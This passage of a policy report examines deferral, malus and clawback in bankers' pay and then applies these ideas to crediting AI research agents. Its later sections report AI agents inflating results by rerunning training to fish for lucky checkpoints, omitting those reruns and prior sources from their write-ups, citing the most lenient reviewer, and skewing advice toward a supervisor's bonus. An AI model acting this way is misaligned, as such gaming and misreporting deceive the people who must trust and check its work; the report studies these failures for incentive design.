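Some banks also still preferred to pay bonuses after almost ten years under the cap, even though it had changed what they paid. Once the cap was lifted, the banks that had relied most on bonuses in 2013 increased the ratio of bonuses to fixed pay for top managers by nearly twice as much as the others.

### Why the effect of deferral is hard to isolate

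Each study in the table compares a group that a policy affected with one that it did not, or affected less.

| Study | Policy | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleymenova and Tuna | UK pay code of 2010, including deferral | UK banks and other UK companies | Systemic risk rose less at banks; more chief executives left voluntarily |
| Cerasi and colleagues | Principles of 2009 | Banks in countries that adopted them and banks elsewhere | Chief executives' pay became more sensitive to risk, with no significant difference between the groups |
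| Babenko and colleagues | Clawback terms | Companies with and without them | Less volatile share prices |
| Chan and colleagues | Voluntary clawback terms | 236 matched pairs of non-financial companies | Less accounting manipulation, more cuts to spending |
| Colonnello and colleagues | EU bonus cap | Board members whose pay had to change and those whose pay did not | Higher fixed pay, no fall in bank risk |
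| De Angelis and colleagues | Removal of the UK bonus cap | UK and EU banks | Higher beta, leverage and pay; little change in tail risk |
| Sakalauskaite and Harris | UK bonus cap | Bankers close to the 200% limit and bankers further below it | Fixed pay grew about 5% faster; total pay unchanged |
| Sakalauskaite and Harris | Longer UK deferral from 2016 | Staff with longer waits and colleagues in the same banks | Total pay rose about 3% more |

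The comparison of UK staff in 2016 comes closest to isolating the effect of deferral, but it measured pay, not risk. Sakalauskaite and Harris say they could not measure the effect on risk because other regulations arrived at the same time, there was no comparable group of banks without the rule, and the benefits of longer deferral may take many years to appear.

Each time the UK changed its deferral rules, other rules changed too. The 2010 code introduced deferral together with payment in shares, while regulators were raising capital requirements. In 2016, longer deferral periods arrived with tougher malus and clawback rules and the Senior Managers Regime, which made named executives personally accountable for parts of the bank. If risk fell after either date, deferral would be only one of several possible reasons.

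Having two groups inside each bank does not solve the problem, because most measures of risk describe the whole bank. A bank has one share price and one level of leverage, which cover both the managers who wait five years for their bonuses and those who wait three. To separate the groups, a researcher would need records of the risks each person or trading desk took, such as how often a desk exceeded its limits or how much its positions lost over the following years. Supervisors can ask banks for such records, but outsiders rarely see them.

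Waiting periods that boards chose themselves offer some indirect evidence. De Angelis and colleagues cite Kolasinski and Yang, who found in 2018 that US financial firms whose chief executives could cash in shares and options sooner had held more subprime mortgage risk and had been more likely to get into distress. This finding addresses the length of the wait more directly than anything in the table. But a board that wanted quick profits might have chosen both the short wait and the subprime mortgages. In that case, a longer wait imposed by a regulator would have changed less than the comparison suggests.

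The UK's shorter deferral periods provide another chance to compare UK and EU banks, because EU banks still have to meet the old EU minimums. The comparison will be difficult because the UK removed its bonus cap only two years before it shortened deferral, and banks are still adjusting. It will also be slow. If regulators are right that UK banks discover about 70% of bad decisions within four years, about 30% of those made in 2026 will still be undiscovered at the end of 2030.

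## How often pay is taken back, and on what grounds

When a bad decision comes to light, the bank has to work out who was responsible, decide how much of their bonus they should lose and then get the money. Official surveys show that banks sometimes cancel unpaid bonuses but very rarely recover those already paid.

### From a loss to a smaller bonus

Suppose a manager's loans begin to default three years after a UK bank awarded the manager a bonus for making them. Someone first has to notice the defaults and suspect that the manager was at fault. The bank then freezes the manager's unvested awards and investigates how much of the loss was due to the manager rather than to colleagues, superiors or the economy. The board's pay committee considers the findings, often with a report from the chief risk officer, and decides what the manager should lose.

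According to the Financial Stability Board's *Legal and regulatory challenges to the use of compensation tools* (2024), boards commonly start with an *in-year adjustment*, which reduces the bonus they are about to award. They then use malus to cut unvested awards, and last use clawback to recover bonuses already paid. If the manager expected £150,000 this year, has £200,000 unvested and received £300,000 in earlier years, a penalty of £250,000 would use up this year's bonus and half of the unvested awards. The bank would need clawback only for a penalty above £350,000. Clawback matters more for people who have left, because they have no current bonus to cut and may have no unvested awards.

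A bank's pay committee may also decide not to cut pay. At Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, the committee did not reduce executives' variable pay despite known weaknesses in how the bank managed risk. The executives already earned less than their peers, and the committee feared that more of them would leave.

### Why cancelling is easier than recovering

A bank that applies malus withholds the pay, and an employee who objects has to sue. With clawback, the bank has to sue if the employee refuses to repay. Suppose a bank wants £200,000 back from a former employee, has a 60% chance of winning and would spend £150,000 on lawyers, win or lose. It would recover £120,000 on average, so suing would lose it an average of £30,000.

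Tax makes recovery harder still. An employee who paid 45% tax on a £100,000 bonus kept £55,000. If the bank demands the full £100,000, the employee has to find the other £45,000 or persuade the tax authority to return it. The Financial Stability Board's *Effective Implementation of FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices and Implementation Standards* (2021) lists further obstacles. The employee may have transferred the shares to someone else, or may have signed a contract before clawback clauses became common. A lawsuit also publicises the bank's failure to spot the problem in time.

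All the jurisdictions surveyed for the Financial Stability Board's *Implementing the FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices and their Implementation Standards* (2017) allowed malus, but the law in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico did not permit clawback. Argentine law treats pay as the employee's property once they receive it. France and Spain have passed special provisions that let banks use clawback despite general labor laws. In Britain, a 2015 Supreme Court ruling from outside banking supported the use of clawback by allowing a contract to impose a penalty that protects a legitimate interest, even if the penalty does not match the loss.

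Some banks have responded by deferring bonuses for longer and using malus instead of clawback. Others hold back part of a departing employee's severance pay for a few years in case a problem surfaces.

### What the official figures show

In the 2017 survey, which covered 2013 to 2015, nine jurisdictions reported that no bank had used malus and 13 reported a limited number of cases. Banks based in the UK and the US used it more often. Clawback was much rarer, with examples only in Italy, the Netherlands, Singapore and the US. Fourteen jurisdictions, including the UK, had no examples even though their laws allowed it.

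By 2021 banks had recovered pay in a few more cases. An Indian bank had recovered pay from a chief executive after significant misreporting of the quality of its assets, and banks in South Korea and the UK had also recovered pay in a few cases. One EU bank recovered a full bonus from employees who still worked there. Another went to arbitration and recovered half, plus its legal costs.

Banks can withhold large amounts of deferred pay that they still hold. Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2017) reported that this practice, called malus, cost bankers in the UK £290 million in 2014.

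These counts miss some penalties. The Financial Stability Board found several people who had returned money voluntarily on condition that nobody named them publicly. The counts also leave out in-year adjustments, which banks use more than malus. If a bank cuts a trader's bonus from £500,000 to £200,000 for breaking the rules, the trader loses £300,000 without any malus or clawback.

### Misconduct, supervision, results and restatements

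Rules on malus and clawback also have to specify what justifies taking pay back. The table compares the four main grounds.

| Ground | What someone has to establish | Where it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal misconduct or serious error | What the person did | EU and UK, malus and clawback | Hard to prove years later |
| Failure of supervision | What the person was responsible for | UK, for managers above the person at fault | Unclear how far up to go |
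| Poor financial results | That the bank or business unit did badly | EU and UK, mainly malus | Penalizes bad luck |
| Accounting restatement | That correct accounts would have produced a smaller bonus | US, listed companies | Misses losses the company reported correctly |

Article 94 of the EU directive requires banks' criteria for malus and clawback to cover staff who took part in, or were responsible for, conduct that caused significant losses, and staff who failed to meet standards of fitness and propriety. The EBA's guidelines add a significant downturn in results and a significant failure of risk management. UK rules distinguish more sharply between the two measures, since a material downturn in results can justify malus, but clawback requires misbehavior, a material error or a material failure of risk management.

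It makes sense to require more than poor results before taking back money already paid, because poor results are weak evidence of fault. Suppose that 900 of a bank's 1,000 lenders are careful and have a 5% chance of a large loss, while the other 100 are careless and have a 20% chance. On average, 45 careful lenders and 20 careless ones will suffer a large loss. If the bank cancels the bonuses of all 65, 69% of the people it penalizes will have done nothing wrong. The rule still encourages care, since a careless lender is four times as likely to lose the bonus, but it also gives careful lenders a reason to turn down good loans that carry some risk.

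Tanaka and Thanassoulis argued in an earlier blog post, *Fixing bankers' pay*, that clawback improves incentives only if bankers expect to lose pay for bad risk management and not simply for bad outcomes. According to City A.M.'s *Bank of England*, a news report on the post, they recognized that judging a decision years later is difficult. Banks would have to keep records of the models and analysis behind important decisions, and have clear standards for judging those decisions. If banks could not do this, Tanaka and Thanassoulis wanted them to use clawback less.

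A penalty for failed supervision gives managers a reason to watch their staff, but someone must decide how far up the management chain it should reach. Since the 2025 reform, UK banks have had to consider cutting the pay of accountable managers along that chain after something goes wrong. Some respondents to the consultation asked what to do when a manager's connection to the problem was unclear, or when market turmoil had contributed. The PRA declined to give further guidance because banks' businesses differ too much. It also left banks to decide how serious an incident must be before they assess who was accountable, so two banks could treat the same failure quite differently.

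The American restatement rule avoids these judgments because it applies regardless of fault. But participants at a Financial Stability Board workshop said that clawback was easier to enforce in southern European courts when the bank could show guilt, even though clawback is also meant to cover unintended harm.

### How a bank can cancel out a clawback rule

Even a clawback that the bank always enforces can fail if shareholders want the bank to take too much risk. *Optimal pay regulation for too-big-to-fail banks* (Thanassoulis and Tanaka, 2018) models a bank whose shareholders want this because its creditors expect a government rescue. If the chief executive's bonus is proportional to the bank's market value, the executive will choose a risky project worth more to shareholders over a safe one worth more to society. The bank pays the bonus after investors have valued the project but before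 anyone knows whether it will succeed.

Thanassoulis and Tanaka (2016), in *Optimising pay regulations to correct for too-big-to-fail*, give an example in which a risky project would make the bank worth 100 but has a 10% chance of ruining it later. Of the 100, 10 comes at the expense of taxpayers and creditors, so society would prefer any safe project worth more than 90. If the executive has to return the whole bonus when the bank fails, the expected bonus from the risky project falls by 10%. An executive who is as patient as the bank will then also prefer any safe project worth more than 90.

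The executive and society agree only at that size of project. Suppose the hidden cost stays at 10 but the risky project is worth 200. The executive would accept a safe project worth 181, although society would prefer the risky one unless the safe one was worth more than 190. If the risky project is worth 50, the executive would turn down a safe one worth 44, although society would accept one worth 41. The clawback therefore makes the executive too cautious about the most valuable projects and not cautious enough about the least valuable.

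Shareholders can also change the bonus formula. Suppose the risky project is worth 100 but carries a 10% chance of losing the bonus to clawback, and the safe alternative is worth 95. With a proportional bonus, the executive chooses the safe project. But if the bonus rises with the cube of the bank's value, the risky project pays about 17% more than the safe one before clawback and about 5% more after allowing for it, so the executive takes the risk. The bank can scale the whole formula down to keep average pay the same.

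A bank can do this with ordinary contracts. Share options have a similar effect, as does a bonus that pays nothing for mediocre results and a lot for excellent ones. Tanaka and Thanassoulis warn that promoting risk-takers, or dismissing staff who miss a demanding target, could do the same. In the Bank of England's experiments, a high target similarly weakened the effect of malus.

A steeper formula could lead the bank to take more risk than it did without the clawback. In the model, the executive knows how investors value each project when choosing between them. Suppose instead that the executive can choose between a safe project worth 95 and a gamble that will make the bank worth either 80 or 108 by bonus time, with equal chances. The gamble is worth 94 on average and has a 10% chance of ruining the bank later. With a proportional bonus and no clawback, the executive picks the safe project.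 With the cubed bonus, the executive would earn about 3% more on average from the gamble than from the safe project, before any clawback. A clawback that the bank always enforced would outweigh this gain. If the bank enforced it only one time in ten, the executive would choose the gamble, which is bad for shareholders as well as for taxpayers.

As a remedy, Thanassoulis and Tanaka propose limiting how steeply pay can rise with the bank's value. In their example, pay could rise by no more than 11% when the bank's value rises by 10%. To set that limit correctly, the regulator would need to know the chances that the bank will fail, that the government will rescue its creditors and that the bank will enforce the clawback. Thanassoulis and Tanaka doubt that regulators could make such a rule foolproof.

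### Three American scandals

The best-known recoveries followed public scandals. Tanaka and Thanassoulis noted that JPMorgan Chase recovered more than $100 million from people linked to the "London Whale" affair of 2012. Traders in its London office had lost the bank about $6 billion on an enormous position in credit derivatives.

Staff at Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. After regulators fined the bank in September 2016, its independent directors cancelled $41 million in unvested shares held by the chief executive, John Stumpf, and $19 million held by Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network. When the directors finished their investigation in April 2017, they took back another $28 million already paid to Stumpf and cancelled share options worth about $47 million that Tolstedt had not yet used. About four-fifths of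 the roughly $135 million the two executives lost was pay that the bank could cancel without collecting any money.

In 2020, Goldman Sachs cancelled or reclaimed $174 million in variable pay over its work for 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund. Bilanz's *Nun will der Bund den Bankern an die Boni* (2026) reports that three of the bank's employees helped the fund sell $6.5 billion of bonds, and that one of them took part in embezzling the money. Senior managers did not react to warnings. The $174 million was about 6% of the $2.9 billion that the bank paid to settle with the US authorities. About $67 million of the $174 million was outstanding pay due to people who had been top managers at the time, including the former chief executive Lloyd Blankfein.

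The thefts from the fund had ended by 2014, six years before the settlement, so a 2014 bonus on a four-year schedule would already have vested. To cancel pay that late, a bank needs longer vesting schedules or the right to cut awards for later years. It also helps if the people concerned have stayed long enough to build up new awards.

At Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, senior people lost pay over misconduct by their staff, so boards can penalize poor supervision when they want to. But these boards were under intense pressure from the authorities and the public, so their decisions are a poor guide to what a bank does about an ordinary bad loan that gets no publicity.

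### Credit Suisse and the Swiss proposals

Credit Suisse's pay scheme took account of risk on paper. According to the Financial Stability Board, the Swiss regulator FINMA found that in practice high risks and misconduct had very little effect on what people earned. FINMA had pressed the bank for years to change this, with only partial success. It did not take stronger legal action because it expected to lose in court.

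In March 2023 UBS took over Credit Suisse with state support. The Swiss government then ordered Credit Suisse to cancel or reduce outstanding bonuses for its top three levels of management, by 100% at the top and 25% at the lowest of the three. Basing the cuts on rank made them quick to apply, because nobody had to establish what each manager had done. But managers challenged the order, and in 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled it unlawful.

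In September 2023 the government suggested that, when a bank receives state aid, the government should be able to make the bank reclaim bonuses from the managers largely responsible. In April 2024 it proposed a firmer legal basis for FINMA to intervene in pay, and rules to make senior managers individually accountable. Under the plans Bilanz described in September 2026, FINMA would be able to force banks to cancel bonuses and even to demand repayment. Bilanz warned that true clawbacks would still be difficult.

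That doubt seems justified. A new law can settle whether FINMA may give the order, which would have helped at Credit Suisse. But the bank would still have to show that a particular manager was responsible and collect money the manager might have spent or moved abroad. The power to cancel unpaid bonuses is therefore likely to be more useful than the power to reclaim paid ones, provided that enough bonuses are still unpaid when the bank gets into trouble.

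### Can a rarely used threat work?

Firms at the Financial Stability Board's 2024 workshop broadly agreed that clawback was "overrated" because it was so hard to apply. Thanassoulis and Tanaka's example shows how much weak enforcement reduces a clawback's effect. With a proportional bonus and certain enforcement, the executive gives up the risky project worth 100 for any safe one worth more than 90. If the bank enforces the clawback half the time, the safe project has to be worth more than 95. If the bank enforces it one time in ten, the safe project has to be worth more than 99, so the clawback has lost nine-tenths of its effect.

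Lawmakers often make up for a low chance of punishment with a heavier penalty, but limited liability prevents banks from doing this with clawbacks. A bank that enforced a clawback one time in ten would have to take ten times the bonus to compensate, and it cannot take more than the whole bonus. Delay weakens the threat further. An executive who discounts the future by 18% a year, the median in PwC's 2024 survey, would give a repayment due in seven years about a quarter of the weight of one due today.

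The usual reply is that a low number of clawbacks does not prove the rules have failed, because if they deterred all misconduct, no bank would need to use them. Studies of American companies with clawback terms give this view some support. Babenko and colleagues found that these companies had less volatile share prices, and Chan and colleagues found that they switched from accounting adjustments to spending cuts. Executives would be unlikely to change their behavior if they expected never to face the penalty.

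Those clawback terms mostly concerned misstated accounts, and a restatement is public and hard for a board to ignore. At Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, by contrast, insiders knew of serious weaknesses, but managers lost little pay until it was too late. The threat of a clawback is probably much weaker when it depends on a committee's willingness to act than when it depends on an event everybody can see, although executives can also plan around a visible event more easily.

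Workshop participants warned that a credible threat of losing pay may stop staff from reporting problems that could trigger it. Suppose a manager with £300,000 in unvested pay discovers a past mistake that has a 50% chance of coming to light before the money vests. If the bank cancels the whole amount whenever it learns of a mistake, reporting it costs the manager £300,000, while keeping quiet costs £150,000 on average. The manager gains financially from reporting the mistake only if the bank lets people who come forward keep more than half of their unvested pay.

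## What counts as pay for an AI research agent

A bank that cancels a bonus takes money from a person who might have acted differently to keep it. With an AI research agent, credit for a claim can go to a model in training, a model already in use, or the developer or operator behind it, and deferral and reversal work differently for each.

| Recipient | Research credit | Deferral | Malus | Clawback |
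|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | A score that changes the model's weights | Store a record of the work and don't update the weights | Replace the stored score with zero or a penalty | Go back to a copy saved before the update, or train against the behavior |
| Deployed model | A note in its instructions or memory, a computing budget, priority for new tasks | Mark the note as provisional and lock the budget | Delete the note and cancel the budget | Correct the note and cut later budgets |
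| Developer or operator | Money, computing time, a rating | Hold the money in escrow and publish the rating as provisional | Cancel the payment | Demand repayment or withdraw the rating |

A language model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it responds. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a person, a program or another model scores the attempt. A training program then adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Once the weights have changed, there is no separate sum to take back, as there is with a banker's bonus. The developer can return to an earlier copy of the model, but that also discards everything the model has learned since.

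A deployed model usually has fixed weights, so it can respond only to information in its input or memory. If one of its claims fails in June, the failure can affect its work in July only if the text it reads then includes that fact. A laboratory can withhold part of the agent's computing time until a claim passes replication, but it can't recover time the agent has already used.

The operator is most like a banker. A company can read the rules, plan around them and go bankrupt before it repays anything, so limited liability applies to it too.

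### Foresight and past rewards

A banker who hears on Monday that the bank will cancel bonuses for bad loans can lend more carefully on Tuesday, before anyone has lost a bonus. A model in training changes only after the program has scored its attempts. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the weights by

η × (R − b) × ∇ log p.

Here R is the attempt's score, b is the average score, and p is the probability that the model would act as it did. The last term, ∇ log p, is the change in the weights that would make those actions more likely, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The update therefore makes attempts that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely.

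The training formula uses only scores the model has already received. A rule that cancels credit for failed claims therefore doesn't affect the weights until a claim fails and the program uses the lower score. An unused penalty can't train a model in this way, although clawback might deter bankers even if banks never use it.

The difference is smaller for models that can read and plan. Such a model can work out from its instructions how someone will score its work, and act accordingly. But whether it takes more care or looks for a way around the check depends largely on what its earlier training rewarded.

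### Rewards that arrive late

Many reinforcement learning programs use a *discount factor*, which reduces a reward for every step between an action and the reward. A step is one action, such as running a command, and may take a second or an hour. With a factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives after n steps counts for 0.99^n of its value, which is 37% after 100 steps, 0.7% after 500 and 0.004% after 1,000. The discount resembles a banker's preference for being paid sooner, except that the developer chooses how strong it is.

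Suppose an agent reports a claim and takes 500 more actions on other projects while another team repeats the experiment. A reward of 1 for a successful replication then counts as less than 0.01. If the agent gets 0.1 immediately for finishing its next task, training will favor rushing to that task over getting the claim right. As with the insurance trader's bonuses, an equal wait doesn't change which of two claims earns the larger reward, but it makes both rewards small compared with any that arrive sooner. Training also has to attribute the reward to the original claim rather than to the 500 actions in between.

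The developer can avoid both problems by saving the whole attempt and updating the model only after the verdict. The verdict then counts as a score given at the end of the attempt, however many months have passed. The discount still applies to the steps within the attempt, but the developer can remove it by setting the discount factor to 1, as is common when a language model receives a single score for each attempt.

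Holding credit until a replication finishes slows learning. Suppose a laboratory could update a model every day, but a replication takes 30 days. If the laboratory waits for each result before starting the next round, it makes about 12 updates a year instead of 365. If it keeps collecting new attempts during the wait, it can update every day after the first month, but each update uses work by a 30-day-old version of the model.

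That work may no longer represent what the model would do. To correct for this, the program can weight each old attempt by how likely the current model would be to repeat it. Small differences add up quickly, so an attempt of 100 actions gets about seven times its original weight if the current model is 2% more likely to take each action, and about 13% of its original weight if the model is 2% less likely. Programs often cap these weights so that a few old attempts don't dominate the update, but a cap makes the correction less accurate.

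### When the model is retired first

A four-year wait, like the one for UK bankers, would outlast most models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.4 in March 2026, according to *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026). A developer can withdraw a model before even a single study is finished. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), a study of 16 models' economic choices, had to leave Gemini 1.5 Pro out of one experiment because Google had already withdrawn it.

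If a model in training is retired before the verdict, the developer can still use the stored attempt to train its successor. The successor did not do the work, but that matters little if it might make the same mistake. The larger problem is that the two models may behave so differently that the old attempt is of little use in training the new one.

For a deployed model, the laboratory could copy the verdict into the successor's memory. This is useful if the successor uses the same tools and methods. Otherwise, the laboratory may cut a careful model's budget because its predecessor was careless. Banks don't have this problem when someone changes jobs, because the deferred bonus and the blame stay with that person.

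Long waits suit operators better than models because the operator will usually still exist when the verdict arrives. A laboratory that holds an operator's payment for two years can release or cancel it even if the operator has replaced the model several times.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes contracts for personal AI agents that work for the same user over weeks, with terms for how long the agent serves, what it remembers and its reputation. The designer affects how much the agent discounts the future by deciding whether the agent's identity continues. For example, an agent with a 10% chance of being replaced each month has only a 28% chance of still being in service when a verdict arrives a year later. The risk of replacement affects the agent's behavior only if it plans ahead and its training has given it a reason to care about the verdict. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* therefore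 treats an agent's response to a contract as an empirical question.

### Whether models respond to stated pay

A laboratory could tell a deployed model that it will earn something for good work. Belotti and colleagues tried this with 23 models on eight short tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small sudokus and copying distorted text. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each set of instructions. Models promised $0.50 for each correct answer got 68.6% right, compared with 68.1% for models told they would earn nothing. Asking the models to act as human participants made no difference either.

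In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) promised five older models $1,000 for a task. The models then rated themselves as more motivated and were more likely to choose that task over another. Threatening a punishment also made them more likely to choose the task. But encouraging messages, including offers of money, did not consistently improve the work, and discouraging messages made it worse. Models told that a task was meaningless wrote shorter answers, which another model judged to be of lower quality.

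Models also respond to incentives in economic games. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which models played both employer and employee. As employers, they preferred contracts with enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust. When the models deliberated more, their behavior moved closer to what economic theory predicts. But a model can play an employee convincingly without the payment affecting how it does real work.

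This evidence suggests that promised credit is more likely to affect which projects an agent chooses than how carefully it carries them out. Neither Belotti and colleagues nor Nahum and colleagues withheld payment until someone had checked the work, so their studies provide little evidence about deferral. The payments were also fictional, and a model might respond differently to credit it could use, such as computing time for its next experiment.

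### How patient language models are

Fish and colleagues asked models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The choices implied yearly interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A dollar due in four years is worth 86 cents today at the lowest rate and 63 cents at the highest. The median UK executive in PwC's 2024 survey took 18% off for each year of waiting, which would make the same dollar worth 45 cents. Adding any of 36 names for the user barely changed the models' answers.

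In these results the models were choosing for a user, so the rates describe financial advice, not how patiently a research agent would wait for its own credit. It's unclear what money would mean to a model choosing for itself. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model said that it had no use for money and had estimated how an impatient person would choose.

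Other tests disagree even on whether models are more patient than people. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model discounted future money more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. Reasoning step by step made a small model less patient and a somewhat larger one more patient. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices followed a smooth curve, with each extra month of waiting reducing a payment's value by a smaller percentage than the last. But for most models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the chance of choosing to wait did not change with the reward and the delay in the expected way.

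Small models may not understand the choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered a small model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the first payment could meet. The model chose the ten-year payment about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. The best commercial models answered correctly at least 95% of the time. Newer models are therefore more consistent, but laboratories still have no reliable figure for an agent's impatience to use in Hoffmann and colleagues' model.

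### Why early judgments of research mislead

Holding back credit is worthwhile only if early judgments of research are often wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents could invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. It compared their methods with a recently published human method that neither model had seen.

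Sol and Fable 5 both reported inflated results. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But it slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% once Epoch accounted for this and excluded gains outside the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Like the agent with 20 variants described earlier, the models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Records of the models' reasoning show that both recognized the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye say this was probably reward hacking (raising a score without doing what it is meant to measure), but they leave open how much was deliberate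 cheating and how much was confusion.

Replication with fresh runs would expose a lucky score, but not a false claim to originality. Both write-ups barely acknowledged the earlier work behind their methods. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training. It never mentioned the source. Someone who repeated Astra's experiment might well get the same score and credit the agent with a discovery.

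In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts judge research by agents running Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personalities that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using AI models, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

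Automated reviews during the project had been more mixed. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were much more critical, and both agents cited the lenient tool's recommendation in their final reports. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. If a laboratory had based pay on the lenient tool's verdict, it would have rewarded two papers that experts rejected. But a strict reviewer might not be a better judge, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about both papers.

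Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. One agent abandoned its headline claim after a rival method did better with the same training budget. More seriously, the agents gave up on promising ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. One of the original authors called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no such signal could work. A laboratory that checked only claims of success would miss this error.

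Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew an AI had written the papers. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw almost all the same problems.

Waiting for a conference to accept a paper would not be a reliable check either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at a leading AI conference reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. An operator could also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

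### Whether rules for people can work on models

Bankers' pay rules assume that people want the money and can take more care to get it. Belotti and colleagues argue that a language model cannot choose to take more care, because its design fixes how much computation it does, regardless of any instructions about pay. If that were generally true, deferring a model's pay could not make it work harder.

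That conclusion goes too far for research agents, because Belotti and colleagues used short tasks and limited each answer to 2,048 *tokens* (words or parts of words), which left little room for extra effort. An agent with six days can run more experiments, test a larger sample or look for errors. The two main agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though the instructions encouraged them to use it. Research agents can therefore do more or less work, but this doesn't show that promised pay would make them do more.

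Holding back credit can change what a model learns even if the model doesn't want the credit or know that anyone is holding it. Suppose an agent in training reports the best of many runs half the time and an honest single run the other half. If the developer scores claims the same day, 80% of the inflated claims and 40% of the honest ones earn 1 point. The average score is 0.6, so inflated claims score 0.2 above average and become more common. If the developer waits for replication before scoring, 10% of the inflated claims and 30% of the honest ones earn the point. The average falls to 0.2, so honest claims score 0.1 above average and training encourages them instead.

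Limited liability caps what bankers can lose, but a developer can give a failed claim any negative score in training. But too harsh a penalty might teach the model to make only trivial claims. If a false claim passes the check, training reinforces the behavior that produced it, so the model may learn to satisfy the people repeating its work instead of being right.

Rules like those for bankers' pay could work more directly on operators, who decide which model to use and how much to spend on each claim. Suppose a cheap setup costs $10 per claim, and 80% of its claims look good at first but only 30% survive replication. A better setup costs $40 per claim, and 85% of its claims look good at first and 60% survive. If a laboratory pays $200 for every claim that looks good at first, the operator earns an average of $150 per claim from the cheap setup and $130 from the better one. If it pays the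 $200 only for claims that survive, the operator earns $50 from the cheap setup and $80 from the better one, before allowing for the cost of waiting.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyzes this kind of choice when the client can't see which model the operator uses or how many tokens it spends. In their theory, the operator switches models once its share of the reward passes a threshold. In simulations using real models' results on two benchmarks, clients and operators that learned by trial and error settled close to the predicted contract. This supports using pay to influence operators, but the contracts did not include deferral.

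An operator's pay may also affect what its agent recommends. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending such as a $75,000 research program. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if profit reached a target. When the forecast changed from just above the target to just below it, models that reported to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts by 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for models that reported to an outside auditor. All the models had instructions to be objective.

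The difference between those two groups could be due to chance, and three of the eight models showed no significant response for the chief executive. A follow-up with four models gave clearer results. A forecast below the target raised the recommended cuts by 12.2% when the bonus went to the model's own supervisor, compared with 4.2% when it went to another executive. In the earlier study by Chan and colleagues, executives under clawback terms also cut research and similar spending to raise short-term profit.

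If agents favor their supervisors' interests in this way, a laboratory that escrows an agent's credit could undermine the escrow by paying the staff who run the agent for quick results. Deferring the staff's pay as well might encourage the agent to recommend more careful work, but So and Imas' main experiment tested only a short-term target.

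## How much research credit to hold, and for how long

Giving credit only for claims that survive replication can lead an operator to choose a better but more expensive setup. For this to work, the laboratory has to hold enough credit to cover the extra cost, and hold it long enough for someone to catch a bad claim.

### The smallest credit that makes care worthwhile

Suppose an operator can do a project carefully or carelessly. Careful work takes extra effort c and produces a sound claim, while careless work produces a bad claim that looks just as good at first. The laboratory holds credit of e and releases it at a set time unless the claim has failed a check by then.

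Let d be the value to the operator today of one unit of credit paid at that time. Let F be the chance that a check has exposed a bad claim by then, and f the chance that a check has wrongly failed a sound one. Careful work is worth d × e × (1 − f) − c, and careless work is worth d × e × (1 − F). Careful work therefore pays at least as well if

d × e × (F − f) ≥ c.

Credit granted immediately doesn't affect the comparison because the operator receives it either way. If sound claims fail a check as often as bad ones, F − f is zero and no amount of credit will make care worthwhile.

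Suppose c is 10 and f is 0.05. If a long wait gives F = 0.70 and d = 0.90, the laboratory must hold at least 10 / (0.90 × 0.65), or 17.1. If a shorter wait gives F = 0.45 and d = 0.925, it must hold at least 27.0. The operator loses less from the shorter wait, but the check catches so many fewer bad claims that the laboratory must hold more credit. The longer wait needs less credit unless the operator is so impatient that d for that wait falls below 0.57.

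These numbers are invented. The condition assumes that the operator understands the rule, is indifferent to risk and cannot hide a fault until after the payment. It also assumes that care guarantees a sound claim, which it rarely does. If care raises the chance of a sound claim by only 30 percentage points, the 17.1 becomes 57.

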